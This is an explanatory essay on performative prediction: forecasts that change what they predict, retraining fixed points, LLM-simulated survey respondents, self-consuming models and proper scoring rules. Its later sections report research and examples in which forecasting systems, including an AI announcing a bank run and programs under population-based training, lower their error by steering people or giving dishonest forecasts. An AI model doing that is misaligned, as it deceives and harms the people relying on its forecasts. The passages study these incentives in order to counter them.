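Most of the reactions to published forecasts that have been measured seem mild enough for a released forecast to still come true. In the earlier night bus example, where residents only partly believed the forecast, a forecast 10 points higher raised ridership by 1 point, a slope of 0.1. The only fixed point is then 20%, the share that would have ridden without any forecast. An office in this position can publish its best private estimate and mostly ignore the reaction. Grunberg and Modigliani similarly concluded that the main difficulty in public prediction is getting the private prediction right. This is sensible where people react weakly, but it fails when they have strong reasons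 to do what others do.

### Adoption

Suppose 10% of a town's residents will join a messaging app whatever happens and 10% never will. After a forecast p, a share 3p² − 2p³ of the other 80% join. This is the chance that at least two of a person's three closest friends join if each does so with probability p, so it suits people who want at least two friends on the app. The response function is

R(p) = 0.1 + 0.8 × (3p² − 2p³).

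Substituting p = 0.5 + u reduces the equation R(p) = p to 0.2u − 1.6u³ = 0, which holds when u is 0 or when u² = 0.125. The fixed points are about 14.6%, 50% and 85.4%. The slope of R is 4.8 × p × (1 − p), which is 0.6 at the two outer points and 1.2 at the middle one, so only the outer points are stable.

If the company announces 45% and then keeps announcing the latest result, the share falls to 44.0%, then 42.9%, then 41.5%. After ten rounds it is below 26% and still falling toward 14.6%. If the company starts at 55% instead, the share rises just as slowly toward 85.4%. With identical residents, a 10-point difference in the first announcement eventually produces a gap of about 71 points in app use. A company can exploit this by choosing its first announcement, though which fixed point it should aim for is a separate question.

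In the app example, almost any forecast looks accurate at first, so even a company that chose its forecast at random would probably seem to be an excellent forecaster. A forecast at distance d from a fixed point misses its own outcome by about (1 − s) × d, where s is the slope. A forecast 1 point from the fixed point therefore misses by 1.6 points at the pool, where the slope is −0.6, but by only 0.2 points at the app's middle fixed point. For the app, no first announcement between 10% and 90% misses its outcome by more than 3 points.

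Palacio-Vera uses "hermits" for people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like the pool's customers, and "trackers" for people who do the same, like the app's users. In his model everyone chooses between two options and revises their expectations when they are wrong. If there are enough hermits, the equilibrium is stable and doesn't depend on what people expect. A forecaster who could predict it privately can also predict it publicly, even without knowing how much people trust her. The pool example helps explain why. After a summer of Saturdays, ticket holders already expect about 56%, so an announcement of 56% tells them nothing new and comes true whether they believe it or not. The pool with the steeper slope suggests that this result depends on people revising their expectations gradually instead of jumping to each new figure.

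If everyone is a tracker, expectations create the equilibrium. Palacio-Vera finds that a public forecast can then come true if people fully believe it, even where no correct private forecast was possible. The forecaster's main obstacle is getting people to believe the forecast rather than knowing what will happen.

### Looking for the fixed point with simulated respondents

A city can estimate R by showing different forecasts to simulated residents, since it can hardly publish eleven forecasts and observe the response to each. The office would tell one set of simulated residents that the city expects 0% to ride, ask what each will do, and record the share who say they will ride. It would repeat this with 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, using fresh copies each time so that earlier figures don't affect the answers. Plotting the recorded shares against the announced ones gives the estimated curve.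 Wherever it crosses the diagonal, the office would test more closely spaced values to locate the crossing and measure the curve's slope there.

This records only first reactions. Real residents also see how full the bus is and hear what their neighbors are doing, and then change their minds again. Mean-field simulation is the nearest existing method that includes such feedback. It is named after a technique that replaces the influence of every individual on every other with the influence of the population as a whole.

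*MF-LLM* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with two language models. One generates a short summary of how the population is behaving. The other uses this summary and a simulated person's profile to generate that person's next action. After each batch of people acts, the first model updates the summary for the next batch. This takes much less computation than having thousands of agents process one another's messages.

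Mi and colleagues tested the method on about 4,500 events from Weibo, a Chinese social network, where users had reacted to news and rumors. Each simulation began with some of the real reactions and then continued on its own. With the population summary, the simulated reactions were 47% closer to the real ones than without it, by a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

To estimate R with this method, the office could put its forecast in the opening summary, run the simulation until behavior settles, record the final share, and start again with another forecast. The Weibo test is only modest evidence that this would work. Each real event produced only one sequence of reactions, so a simulation can match that sequence without being right about what would have followed a different opening. The test also measured features of people's posts, such as mood and stance, rather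 than choices like whether to take a bus.

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that simulated people react too strongly to one another. The team took an experiment in which 341 people rated how far they believed statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw other participants' ratings, and could then change their own. They repeated it with 12 language models, giving each model every participant's demographics and personality scores. The team then measured how strongly the change in a participant's rating correlated with the gap between their first rating and the average of the others' ratings. The correlation was about 0.33 for people and averaged 0.47 for the six models that do not reason before answering. Eleven of the 12 models followed others more closely than people did, and the difference was statistically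 significant for eight. All 12 were open-weight models, some very small, and none was among the strongest available in 2026, so newer ones may conform less.

If simulated residents conform too much, the simulation can produce fixed points that do not exist in reality. Suppose the real response to the app forecast is R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6 × (3p² − 2p³), because 20% of residents will join regardless and 20% never will. This curve has only one fixed point, at 50%, which is stable because the slope there is 0.9. If the simulation turns half of these independent people into followers, it produces the earlier curve, with its three fixed points. The company would then think its first announcement determined whether the app succeeded, when the share would actually drift toward 50% from any starting point. Simulated respondents who vary too little can cause the same mistake because they also make the curve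 too steep, as in the example with residents' personal minimums.

Errors in the level of the curve matter too. If a simulation of the app with three fixed points gives answers that are all 3 points too low, the two higher fixed points disappear, leaving only one, near 9%. Three points is a small error for a simulation, since Morris and colleagues' simulated polls were off by more than twice as much. A simulation might still show whether people react weakly or strongly to a forecast, but on present evidence it can't be trusted to count the fixed points of a curve that runs this close to the diagonal.

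### What real data would be needed

One published forecast and its outcome give one point on the curve, and the slope test needs at least two. If the pool's manager can't decide between forecasts of 50% and 60%, she could toss a coin every Friday for 20 weeks to choose which to announce. If the weather and other chance events move attendance by about 5 points in a typical week, and she announces each figure ten times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The forecasts are 10 points apart, so the standard error of the slope is about 0.22. That is enough to tell a slope of −0.6 from one of −1.2, but not from one of −0.4. She would also need to check that a crowded Saturday doesn't keep people away the following week.

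The office could not measure R by running a similar experiment within its own city, with some residents sent a forecast of 10% and others a forecast of 50%, because both groups would use the same buses. Residents who had read 10% would find a bus partly filled by those who had read 50%. The experiment would measure how people first react to the forecast, as the Danish poll experiments do, but not where ridership ends up once everyone has read the same one.

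Researchers can measure R itself only if everyone who affects the outcome sees the same forecast. A new night bus starts only once per city, so the office would need a group of comparable cities, each publishing a figure chosen at random. If ridership differs between those cities by about 3 points for reasons unrelated to the forecast, and the published figures vary by about 10 points, nine cities give the slope a standard error of about 0.1. That is just enough to distinguish a slope of 0.9, which gives one equilibrium in the app example, from a slope of 1.2, which gives three. To test a simulation, researchers would record its predicted curve before any city publishes, then compare the curve's height and slope with the results.

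A city that runs such an experiment honestly can vary its forecast only within the range it finds plausible. False download counts did little harm in Salganik and Watts's music market, but publishing 10% while expecting 40% would mislead people who plan their journeys around the figure. The city can therefore learn how much the outcome changes with the forecast near its best guess, but nothing about a second equilibrium far away.

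## What happens when the model is updated on behavior it caused

The pool manager updated a very simple model on behavior it had caused when she announced last Saturday's attendance as her next forecast. The transport office would do the same with a much larger model if it fine-tuned its simulated residents on last year's ridership, because those riders had read its forecast and used a timetable that depended on it.

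*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) describes two public systems that affect the data they later receive. A Mexican system selects households for social services, which changes the later data on those households. A clinical system predicts which HIV patients will stop coming for care. Staff contact the patients at risk, so the next version is trained on data from patients the staff have already tried to help.

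### The distribution map

The standard mathematical treatment comes from a 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, also called *Performative Prediction*. They represent a model by its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D gives D(θ), the data that result when somebody uses the model θ. Unlike the response function R, which turned one published number into one outcome, D turns a model that may make a different prediction for every person into a population of people and outcomes.

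D also covers changes in the facts a model uses to make its predictions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a family that learns a model predicts a child's success as a student from the number of books at home. The family buys books and the child's prediction improves, but she may be no better a student than before.

The sensitivity ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model. D is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and φ,

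W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − φ‖.

The right side contains the distance between the two models' parameters. W is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance it moves. For a yes-or-no choice, W is the difference between the two rates of "yes". If ε is 0, the model has no effect on the data.

Suppose a running club emails its members every Thursday with a forecast t of the share who will come on Saturday, and t is the model's only parameter. Members like company, so the share that comes rises with the forecast and equals 0.3 + 0.5t. Raising the forecast by 10 percentage points raises attendance by 5 percentage points, so ε is 0.5.

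### The retraining theorem

In repeated retraining, a developer releases a model, collects the data that follow, finds the model with the lowest average loss on those data, and releases that one next. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model θ predicts a data point z. In symbols,

θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₖ).

Suppose the club scores its forecast t by squared error, (y − t)², where y is 1 for a member who comes and 0 for one who doesn't. The share of members who came has the lowest error, so the club announces last Saturday's share as its next forecast. Starting from 30%, its forecasts are 45%, 52.5%, 56.25% and so on, approaching 60%, where forecast and attendance agree. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produced gives back the same model.

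Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model under three conditions. The loss must be γ-strongly convex in the parameters, which means that its graph is a bowl whose curvature is at least γ everywhere. It must be β-smooth in the data, so that changing a data point by one unit changes the slope of the bowl by at most β. Finally, ε must be below γ/β. If θ\* is the stable model, then after k rounds

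‖θₖ − θ\*‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ × ‖θ₀ − θ\*‖.

For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the club's retraining converges if ε is below 1. Since ε is 0.5, each round halves the forecast's distance from 60%. Starting from 30%, the forecast is within 0.03 percentage points of 60% after ten rounds.

The proof compares what happens to two models, θ and φ, after one round. Let G(θ) be the best model for the data D(θ), and G(φ) the best one for D(φ). The two sets of data are at most ε‖θ − φ‖ apart, so by smoothness the average slope of the loss at any given point differs between them by at most εβ‖θ − φ‖. G(φ) lies at the bottom of the bowl for φ's data, where the slope is zero. On θ's data, the slope at G(φ) is therefore at most εβ‖θ − φ‖. But strong convexity makes the slope grow by at least γ for every unit of distance from the bottom, G(θ). A point with so small a slope must be close to the bottom, which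 gives

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) × ‖θ − φ‖.

If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together. Banach's fixed point theorem then guarantees that retraining leaves exactly one model unchanged and that repeated retraining converges to it from any starting model.

Retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Without strong convexity, the model can jump between extremes forever, however small ε is. Suppose θ ranges from −1 to 1, the loss is θ × y, and the outcome is y = εθ. If y is even slightly positive, the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Moving there makes y negative, so the loss is then lowest at θ = 1, and the cycle repeats because the loss has no curvature to limit how far the model moves. Without smoothness, a small change in the data can shift the best model a long way. If ε is too large, people overreact by more than retraining can correct, as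 at the pool where the slope was −1.2.

### When people respond strongly

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls the assumption of weak, smooth influence "patently false in practice". It gives the example of decisions with a cutoff. If a doctor treats every patient above a certain risk score, a tiny change in one patient's score can determine whether she is treated.

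In a large population, such jumps mostly average out, as they do when each resident decides about the night bus. The jumps matter when many people have the same score or when one office decides for everybody.

When ρ = εβ/γ is above 1, a stable model may still exist, but finding it can be very hard. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that the problem is PPAD-complete even when ρ is barely above 1, the loss is squared error and the data respond linearly. It is therefore as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game, and computer scientists doubt that any method can do that efficiently. The result is about worst cases with many parameters. The pool manager's model had only one parameter, and she could reach her fixed point by averaging.

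A forecaster can get around this difficulty by choosing at random among several models. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that a stable mixture always exists, however people respond. The forecaster can build one from the successive models produced by any "no-regret" method, which is a method whose average loss ends up about as low as that of the best single model in hindsight.

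In the earlier Covid example, officials prevent the outbreak only if the forecast is above 50%. A forecaster who retrains on the latest outcome alternates between 0% and 100% and is wrong every time. If she uses the average of all past outcomes instead, her forecasts are 0%, 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60%, 50%, 57%, and they close in on 50%. They stay near 50% because outbreaks happen about half the time, and in the long run no constant forecast would have done better on those outcomes. But each forecast still misses by about 50 percentage points, so it is useless to anyone who wants to know whether an outbreak is coming.

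Building a mixture also takes many releases. Farina and Perdomo's fastest method needs a number roughly proportional to the number of parameters, and they prove that in the worst case no method can use many fewer if the mixture must be very close to stable. A language model has billions of parameters, but Farina and Perdomo note that a large social media platform may manage only a few dozen releases a year. The night bus forecast is released once a year. If ρ is at most 1, though, the forecaster can average the models in the mixture to get a single stable model.

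### A stable model need not be the most accurate

At the running club, retraining settles at a forecast of 60%, which matches the turnout it produces. The average squared error is then 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If the club announced 100% instead, 80% of members would come. The squared error would be 0 for each of them and 1 for each of the other 20%, an average of 0.20. The exaggerated forecast therefore has the lower error.

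For any forecast t, the error is 0.3 − 0.1t, so it falls as the forecast rises. A forecast of 100% is performatively optimal, because it has the lowest error when each forecast is judged on the attendance it would produce. But it is not stable, because a club that retrained after announcing 100% would announce 80% next, then 70%, then 65%, and would eventually return to 60%.

The 100% forecast has the lower error because it makes members easier to predict. Even a forecaster who knows the exact rate can't tell which members will come, and the error from this is 0.24 when 60% come but only 0.16 when 80% do. Forecasting 100% when 80% come adds 0.2², or 0.04, which brings the total to 0.20, still below 0.24.

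The club would never discover this from its attendance records at 60%, because they don't show what members do after reading a forecast of 100%. The data that follow a model's release are enough to check whether it is stable, but Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that checking whether it is optimal means comparing it with every other model on the data each of those would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable models to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges what they already believe.

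The difference between a stable model and an optimal one hardly matters if people respond weakly to the forecast. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that the two models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. For the club, L is 1, so the limit is 50 percentage points, and the two are actually 40 apart. If the share that comes were instead 0.54 + 0.1t, a response as weak as in the earlier night bus example, the stable forecast would still be 60%, but the optimal one would be only 61.25% and would lower the error by about 0.0001.

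Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that stable models can be far from optimal and look for the optimum directly. They identify conditions under which the error after release is bowl-shaped, so a forecaster can find the lowest point by making small changes to the model and keeping those that reduce the error. But testing each change means releasing the model to people who will respond to it.

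### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a new model's error after release into two parts: its error on the data people produce now, and the change in that error once people respond to the new model. Learning reduces the first part, while steering lowers the error by changing people's behavior.

Suppose the club currently announces 60% and is considering announcing 100%. On current data, where 60% come, the new forecast would have an error of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the current one. A club that only learned would reject it. Once members respond to the new forecast, however, its error falls from 0.40 to 0.20, which is below 0.24. The gain from steering more than makes up for the poorer fit to current data, whether or not anyone at the club intended to steer.

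How much a forecaster can gain this way depends on how much it can change people's behavior. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure called performative power, the largest average change in people's outcomes that a firm could cause with any action available to it. The club could change attendance the most by lowering its forecast from 60% to 0%, which would cut attendance from 60% to 30%. If the lower forecast makes no member more likely to attend, the club's performative power is 30 points.

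Under suitable conditions, the gain from steering is at most a constant times performative power, so a firm with no such power can benefit only from learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to the difference between a company that must accept the market price and one that can set it. In a simple economic model, performative power is greatest for a monopoly, grows when a firm can personalize its predictions, and disappears when two firms offer identical services.

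### The online search experiment

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured performative power in web search in *An engine not a camera*. Their practical motivation was antitrust law. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2024.

The researchers built a browser extension that, at random for each search, swapped two results, hid advertisements or shopping boxes, did both, or left the page alone. It made any changes in about 40 milliseconds, before the page appeared, and early testers gave no sign of noticing. From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 participants produced 56,971 clicks, of which the researchers kept 45,625 after cleaning the data. Almost 99% were on Google.

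When the extension swapped Google's top two results, the share of clicks going to the original first result fell from 43% to 24%. Swapping it with the third result reduced its share by 27 points, more than half its clicks. The effect was largest on the 3.2% of searches where a shopping box appeared. On those searches, the original first result got 66% fewer clicks when it was second on a page with ads and boxes than when it was first with neither above it.

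In every order the researchers tried, the first result got the most clicks on average. They conclude that all of these rankings were close to performatively stable. A model that ranked results by clicks would tend to put the same result first again, whichever one was there before. Quality still mattered, since Google's own first choice got more clicks in the top position than other results did there.

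The researchers recruited the participants personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for the public. But the European Commission had reported a similar effect in the UK for a drop of two places, so the result is probably not limited to this group.

An online shop that ranks products by the preferences of simulated customers could run into the same problem. Suppose the simulation wrongly predicts that customers prefer one kettle to another. The shop lists that kettle first, real customers click on it more, and the shop fine-tunes the simulation on their clicks. The wrong preference is now in the training data as real behavior. To find the mistake, the shop would have to swap the order of the kettles for some visitors, as the browser extension did.

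### How simulated answers get into training data

Language models can pick up the effects of earlier models from ordinary text, even if no one decides to retrain on them. If a language model trains on the news story that reported Heartland Forward's simulated 88% as a share of Americans, it may learn the figure as a survey result. Simulated respondents built on that model may then repeat it.

People also change what they write and think after using AI. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that biased writing assistants shift users' opinions on the topic they are writing about, and that AI help makes people's work more alike. A model trained only on text from real people could therefore still pick up some of an earlier model's opinions.

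Groups can also drop out of the data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a "sampling feedback loop", in which decisions change how many people from each group appear in the next round of data. Suppose the transport office updates its simulated residents by interviewing riders. If a forecast of crowded buses leads older people to stop riding, the office interviews fewer of them, and the next simulation represents them less accurately. After several rounds, older riders could disappear from the data.

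### When these loops lose variety

Small preferences can add up if a developer trains a model on selected examples of its own output. Suppose a company asks its simulated customers whether they like a product, and half say "yes" and half say "no". Analysts keep the answers that seem most realistic and find "yes" a little more believable, so each round of selection multiplies the odds of "yes" by 1.2. If the company trains each new version only on the selected answers, 86% say "yes" after ten rounds and 97% after twenty. If half the training data in each round are instead real answers, split evenly between "yes" and "no", the share of simulated customers who say "yes" settles at about 54%.

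Wei, Xie and colleagues study a harder version of this problem, in which the people who select the output gradually come to prefer whatever the model produces most. If the model trains only on selected output, any item with a large enough early lead in both the model's output and people's preferences will take over completely, which they call "winner lock-in". If each round includes enough data from a fixed outside source, the system has only one equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point.

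How much other data is enough depends on how consistently people pick the options they prefer. Wei, Xie and colleagues prove a limit on how much one round of selection can magnify the difference between two models, which is always above six. This limit alone can guarantee stability only if selected output makes up less than a sixth of the training data. If people pick their favorite option over their least favorite 88% of the time, the guarantee requires a share below 1%. Many loops with a much larger share are probably stable too, like the one that settles at 54%, but the guarantee doesn't cover them. The team's experiments support the theory, though they used image models and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

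Real data therefore keep a simulation varied, but companies buy simulations mostly to avoid collecting real data. A company that replaces all its surveys saves the most money but has no new data to correct the loop. Old surveys are a cheap substitute, and they fit the theorem because its outside source never changes. They would prevent a collapse but would also keep pulling the simulated customers toward opinions that real customers may no longer hold.

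Models that train on one another's output also become more alike. Suppose surveys find that 20% of residents in one city and 40% in another would ride a night bus. Each city trains its simulation half on its own survey and half on the other simulation's output. The two simulations settle at about 26.7% and 33.3%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to about 7, even though no resident has changed their mind.

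Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, analyze networks of such models. If an equilibrium exists, the network returns to it after a small disturbance as long as the disturbance shrinks as it passes from model to model. Whether it shrinks depends on how much weight each model gives to synthetic data and on which models learn from which. They also show that exchanging output limits how different the models can remain. They tested this on artificial data and small images, not on simulated respondents, but it suggests that agreement between two companies' simulations is weak evidence that either is right, particularly if both rely on the same few language models.

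Evidence from real users is more limited. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examines whether people and chatbots can reinforce each other until a whole population confidently believes something false. In its mathematical model, this requires a feedback loop and too much trust in the AI. In its simulations, variety falls before beliefs become fixed. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the variety of concepts fell around the release of new model versions, which the paper calls partial support. The users or their tasks may have changed at those times, so the drop doesn't establish that the models narrowed anyone's thinking.

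### Language models and people who remember

The retraining theorem assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that each round of retraining finds its lowest point. But a large language model's loss, as a function of its parameters, has many valleys, and its developers start each round from the previous version and stop when the results are good enough. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a simulated population will stabilize after repeated fine-tuning, though it may still do so.

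Measuring sensitivity by parameters is also unnatural here, because residents would respond the same way to a forecast of 30% from two very different language models. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. For a city that publishes a single figure, the problem then reduces to the response function R, whose slope the city can at least try to measure.

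Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the distribution map well enough to simulate it can retrain many times without releasing anything. Simulated respondents may be poorly suited to this, because the language models that Proma and colleagues tested followed other people's opinions too closely. Even a modest error of that kind makes the forecast considerably less accurate. If the club's simulated members respond with a slope of 0.6 instead of 0.5, retraining inside the simulation settles at 75% instead of 60%. When the club announces 75%, only 67.5% come.

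The basic theory also assumes that people have no memory. As Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment reacts to each model "as if it were the first model deployed". But club members would notice if the club announced 100% and only 80% came. Suppose this halves their response to the next forecast, so the share that comes is now 0.3 + 0.25t. If the club announces 100% again, 55% come and the squared error is 0.45, nearly twice that of the honest forecast. An exaggeration that lowered the error the first time can raise it the second time, so the apparent advantage of steering depends partly on people forgetting.

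Other researchers have extended the theory to data that depend on earlier models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a 2022 proof by Brown and colleagues that retraining can still converge in this case if the response is weak enough in a broader sense. Farina and Perdomo's mixtures remain stable even if people respond to the entire history of forecasts. But their guarantee compares models only on the data that actually arose, so it doesn't show how members would have behaved if the club had been honest from the start.

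De Unánue and Sobrino think that looking for an equilibrium is a mistake, because institutions and the people they serve keep changing together. They would have an agency continually monitor its model and check whether it does better than the agency's current practice. Their objection matters more when people respond strongly to the forecast and the forecast is rarely updated. With yearly forecasts and a slope of 0.1, a city that starts 30 points from the stable forecast gets within one point in two years. With a slope of 0.5, it takes five years, and by then the city's fares, districts and taxi services may all have changed.

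## Which self-consistent forecast gets chosen

When several forecasts would come true, as with the messaging app, the starting point determines which one retraining settles on. Forecasters who are paid for accuracy and developers who keep whichever AI model was most accurate both have a reason to favor some forecasts over others. The forecast they favor may not be the one people would want to come true.

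### Scoring rules and honesty

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast after the event. It is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe, and strictly proper if they expect a worse score for reporting anything else. Squared error, where lower is better, is strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that a music festival has an 80% chance of selling out. If she reports 80%, her expected error is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. If she reports 70% or 90%, it is 0.17. The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also strictly proper. Developers use it to train large language models.

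When a forecast affects the event, honest reporting may no longer minimize the forecaster's expected error, which is why the running club could lower its error by announcing 100%. Suppose people buy tickets sooner if they hear that the festival will probably sell out, so that the chance of selling out is R(p) = 0.64 + 0.2p, where p is the announced probability. The only forecast that matches the resulting chance is still 80%, with an expected error of 0.16. But if the forecaster says 90%, the chance rises to 82% and her expected error falls to 0.154.

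Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, analyze this problem for forecasters who know how people will respond. They call a forecast honest if the forecaster still believes it after allowing for the effect of announcing it, which makes it a fixed point. They prove that every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes rewards a dishonest forecast, even when people respond weakly and only one honest forecast exists. For a response function drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, there is zero probability that the best-scoring forecast is both honest and strictly between 0 and 1.

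For squared error and a yes-or-no event, a short calculation shows why. The expected error of a forecast p is R(p) × (1 − p)² + (1 − R(p)) × p². At its lowest point between 0 and 1, the derivative is zero, which gives

p − R(p) = s × (p − 0.5),

where s is the slope of R at p. The left side is the gap between the forecast and the truth. It disappears only if the forecast has no effect at that point (s = 0) or happens to be 50%. At the festival, the gap is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percentage points. Since no forecast is more than 50 points from 50%, the gap is at most half the slope, so it shrinks as people respond less. With a slope of 0.1, it cannot exceed 5 points.

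Oesterheld and colleagues also generated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. On average, the best-scoring forecast differed from the truth by the equivalent of moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. Random cases can't show how large the gap would be for real forecasts, but they suggest it needn't be negligible.

Changing the scoring rule helps only when there are two possible outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues can then make the gap as small as they like, provided they know a limit on how strongly people respond. But the rewards for accuracy have to vary enormously. A forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. With three or more outcomes, as in an election with three candidates, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength.

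A city can avoid much of the problem by grading the forecaster on totals. A forecaster graded on predicting whether each resident will ride the bus can score better by making residents more predictable. If the transport office instead compares the published share of riders with the actual share, chance barely affects the result in a large city, and the forecaster gets the lowest error by publishing a fixed point. The forecast is then honest, but this grading doesn't determine which fixed point the forecaster picks.

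### Accuracy and the choice between fixed points

At a fixed point R(p) = p, so the expected squared error for a yes-or-no outcome is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p × (1 − p).

The messaging app had fixed points at 14.6%, 50% and 85.4%. When a forecaster predicts whether each resident will join, the errors are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.125. The outer two tie and beat the middle one because it is easier to guess whether a resident will join when most residents join or few do. Residents might prefer the middle one, for example if half of them are happier with a rival app, but their preferences aren't part of the error calculation. If the company grades only the forecast of the total, all three tie with almost no error.

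Oesterheld and colleagues give an example much like Merton's bank. A newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under their formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected squared error, 0.09, even though a run is far more likely after the 90% forecast.

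The AI can lower its expected error further by exaggerating. If it announces a 100% chance of a run, the formula gives a 94.6% chance of one and an expected error of 0.054, the lowest of any forecast. An AI chosen purely for accuracy on this measure would therefore announce a bank run and almost always cause one.

### Seeking influence and drifting into it

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is a short story about a forecasting system that exists to maximize accuracy and ends up interfering with the world. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes the story's darkest worry, that "a boot stamping on a face forever is a nice reliable outcome". The post also collects similar real cases, such as states imposing permanent surnames partly to make people easier to tax and conscript. Officials chose to impose the surnames, so this case is evidence that making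 people predictable can be useful, but not that an AI model would learn to do it.

The post also describes the opposite incentive, in which someone who bets on an event and can influence it may profit by making it less predictable to everyone else. Before Michigan's 2018 Senate race, an obscure firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a contract on her reelection fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. The firm denied trying to move the market, but anyone who knew the poll was coming could have profited from the fall.

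An AI system seeks influence if it predicts how people would react to each possible forecast and then picks the forecast with the best expected score. It can also gradually become more influential without representing people's reactions, if its training happens to favor versions whose forecasts steer people.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this kind of drift in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A news site's model could lower its error by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to predict. That incentive exists whether or not anyone intends it, but training a model only on the error of each separate prediction keeps it hidden. The researchers wanted to know which training methods would reveal it.

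In the researchers' simplest test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. But whenever it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero on the next round and therefore easy to predict. Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never exploited this. The researchers then kept the same measure of success but switched to population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the surviving programs often sacrificed accuracy on the second number to make the first one predictable.

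They found a similar effect in a simulated news site, where population-based training raised accuracy faster but also changed readers' interests faster and further. Moving the programs between separate copies of their environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier steering, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but not on the news site. Because the programs were tiny and the researchers had designed the simulated readers to be easy to influence, the experiments show how drift can happen but not how common it is.

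A company could set up the same kind of selection by accident. Suppose it runs 20 versions of a simulated population, publishes their forecasts for different festivals, and keeps the versions with the lowest error. A version that forecasts 90% when the honest forecast is 80% has a slight advantage. Its expected error is only 0.006 lower, so the company would need more than 10,000 forecasts from each version to distinguish the advantage from chance. In the bank example, a few hundred would be enough. Drift is therefore a more serious concern when people respond strongly to forecasts or a company makes a huge number of them.

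Steering can also make it harder for a forecaster to learn. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In their worst case, the people in the sample make a forecast come true while the wider population does the opposite. For example, an app's current users might follow its predictions while potential users react against them.

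In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor on a fixed set of past data and choosing between versions using only those data. Developers would not consider accuracy after release, so nothing would reward a version for what its forecasts caused. The predictor could still estimate those effects. If several forecasts would come true, separate software would choose one by explicit criteria that people can audit, mainly safety. If none would, it would choose one that came close to being true.

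No experiment has tested this theoretical argument yet. It also has a drawback, since a buyer would naturally want to choose the simulation that was most accurate last year. But it separates finding the forecasts that would come true from choosing among them, two tasks that an accuracy score combines.

### Making forecasters compete

Asking for a separate forecast for each possible action, as Boeken and colleagues suggested for the Covid example, gives the forecaster a new way to steer the decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital where 90% of a certain type of patient die without extra care and 20% die with it. The hospital can check only the forecast for the action it takes. If the forecaster is honest, the hospital gives the extra care, and her expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If she falsely claims that 95% would die with extra care, the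 hospital withholds it and checks only her accurate forecast of 90% deaths without it. Her expected squared error falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, but 70 more of every 100 patients die.

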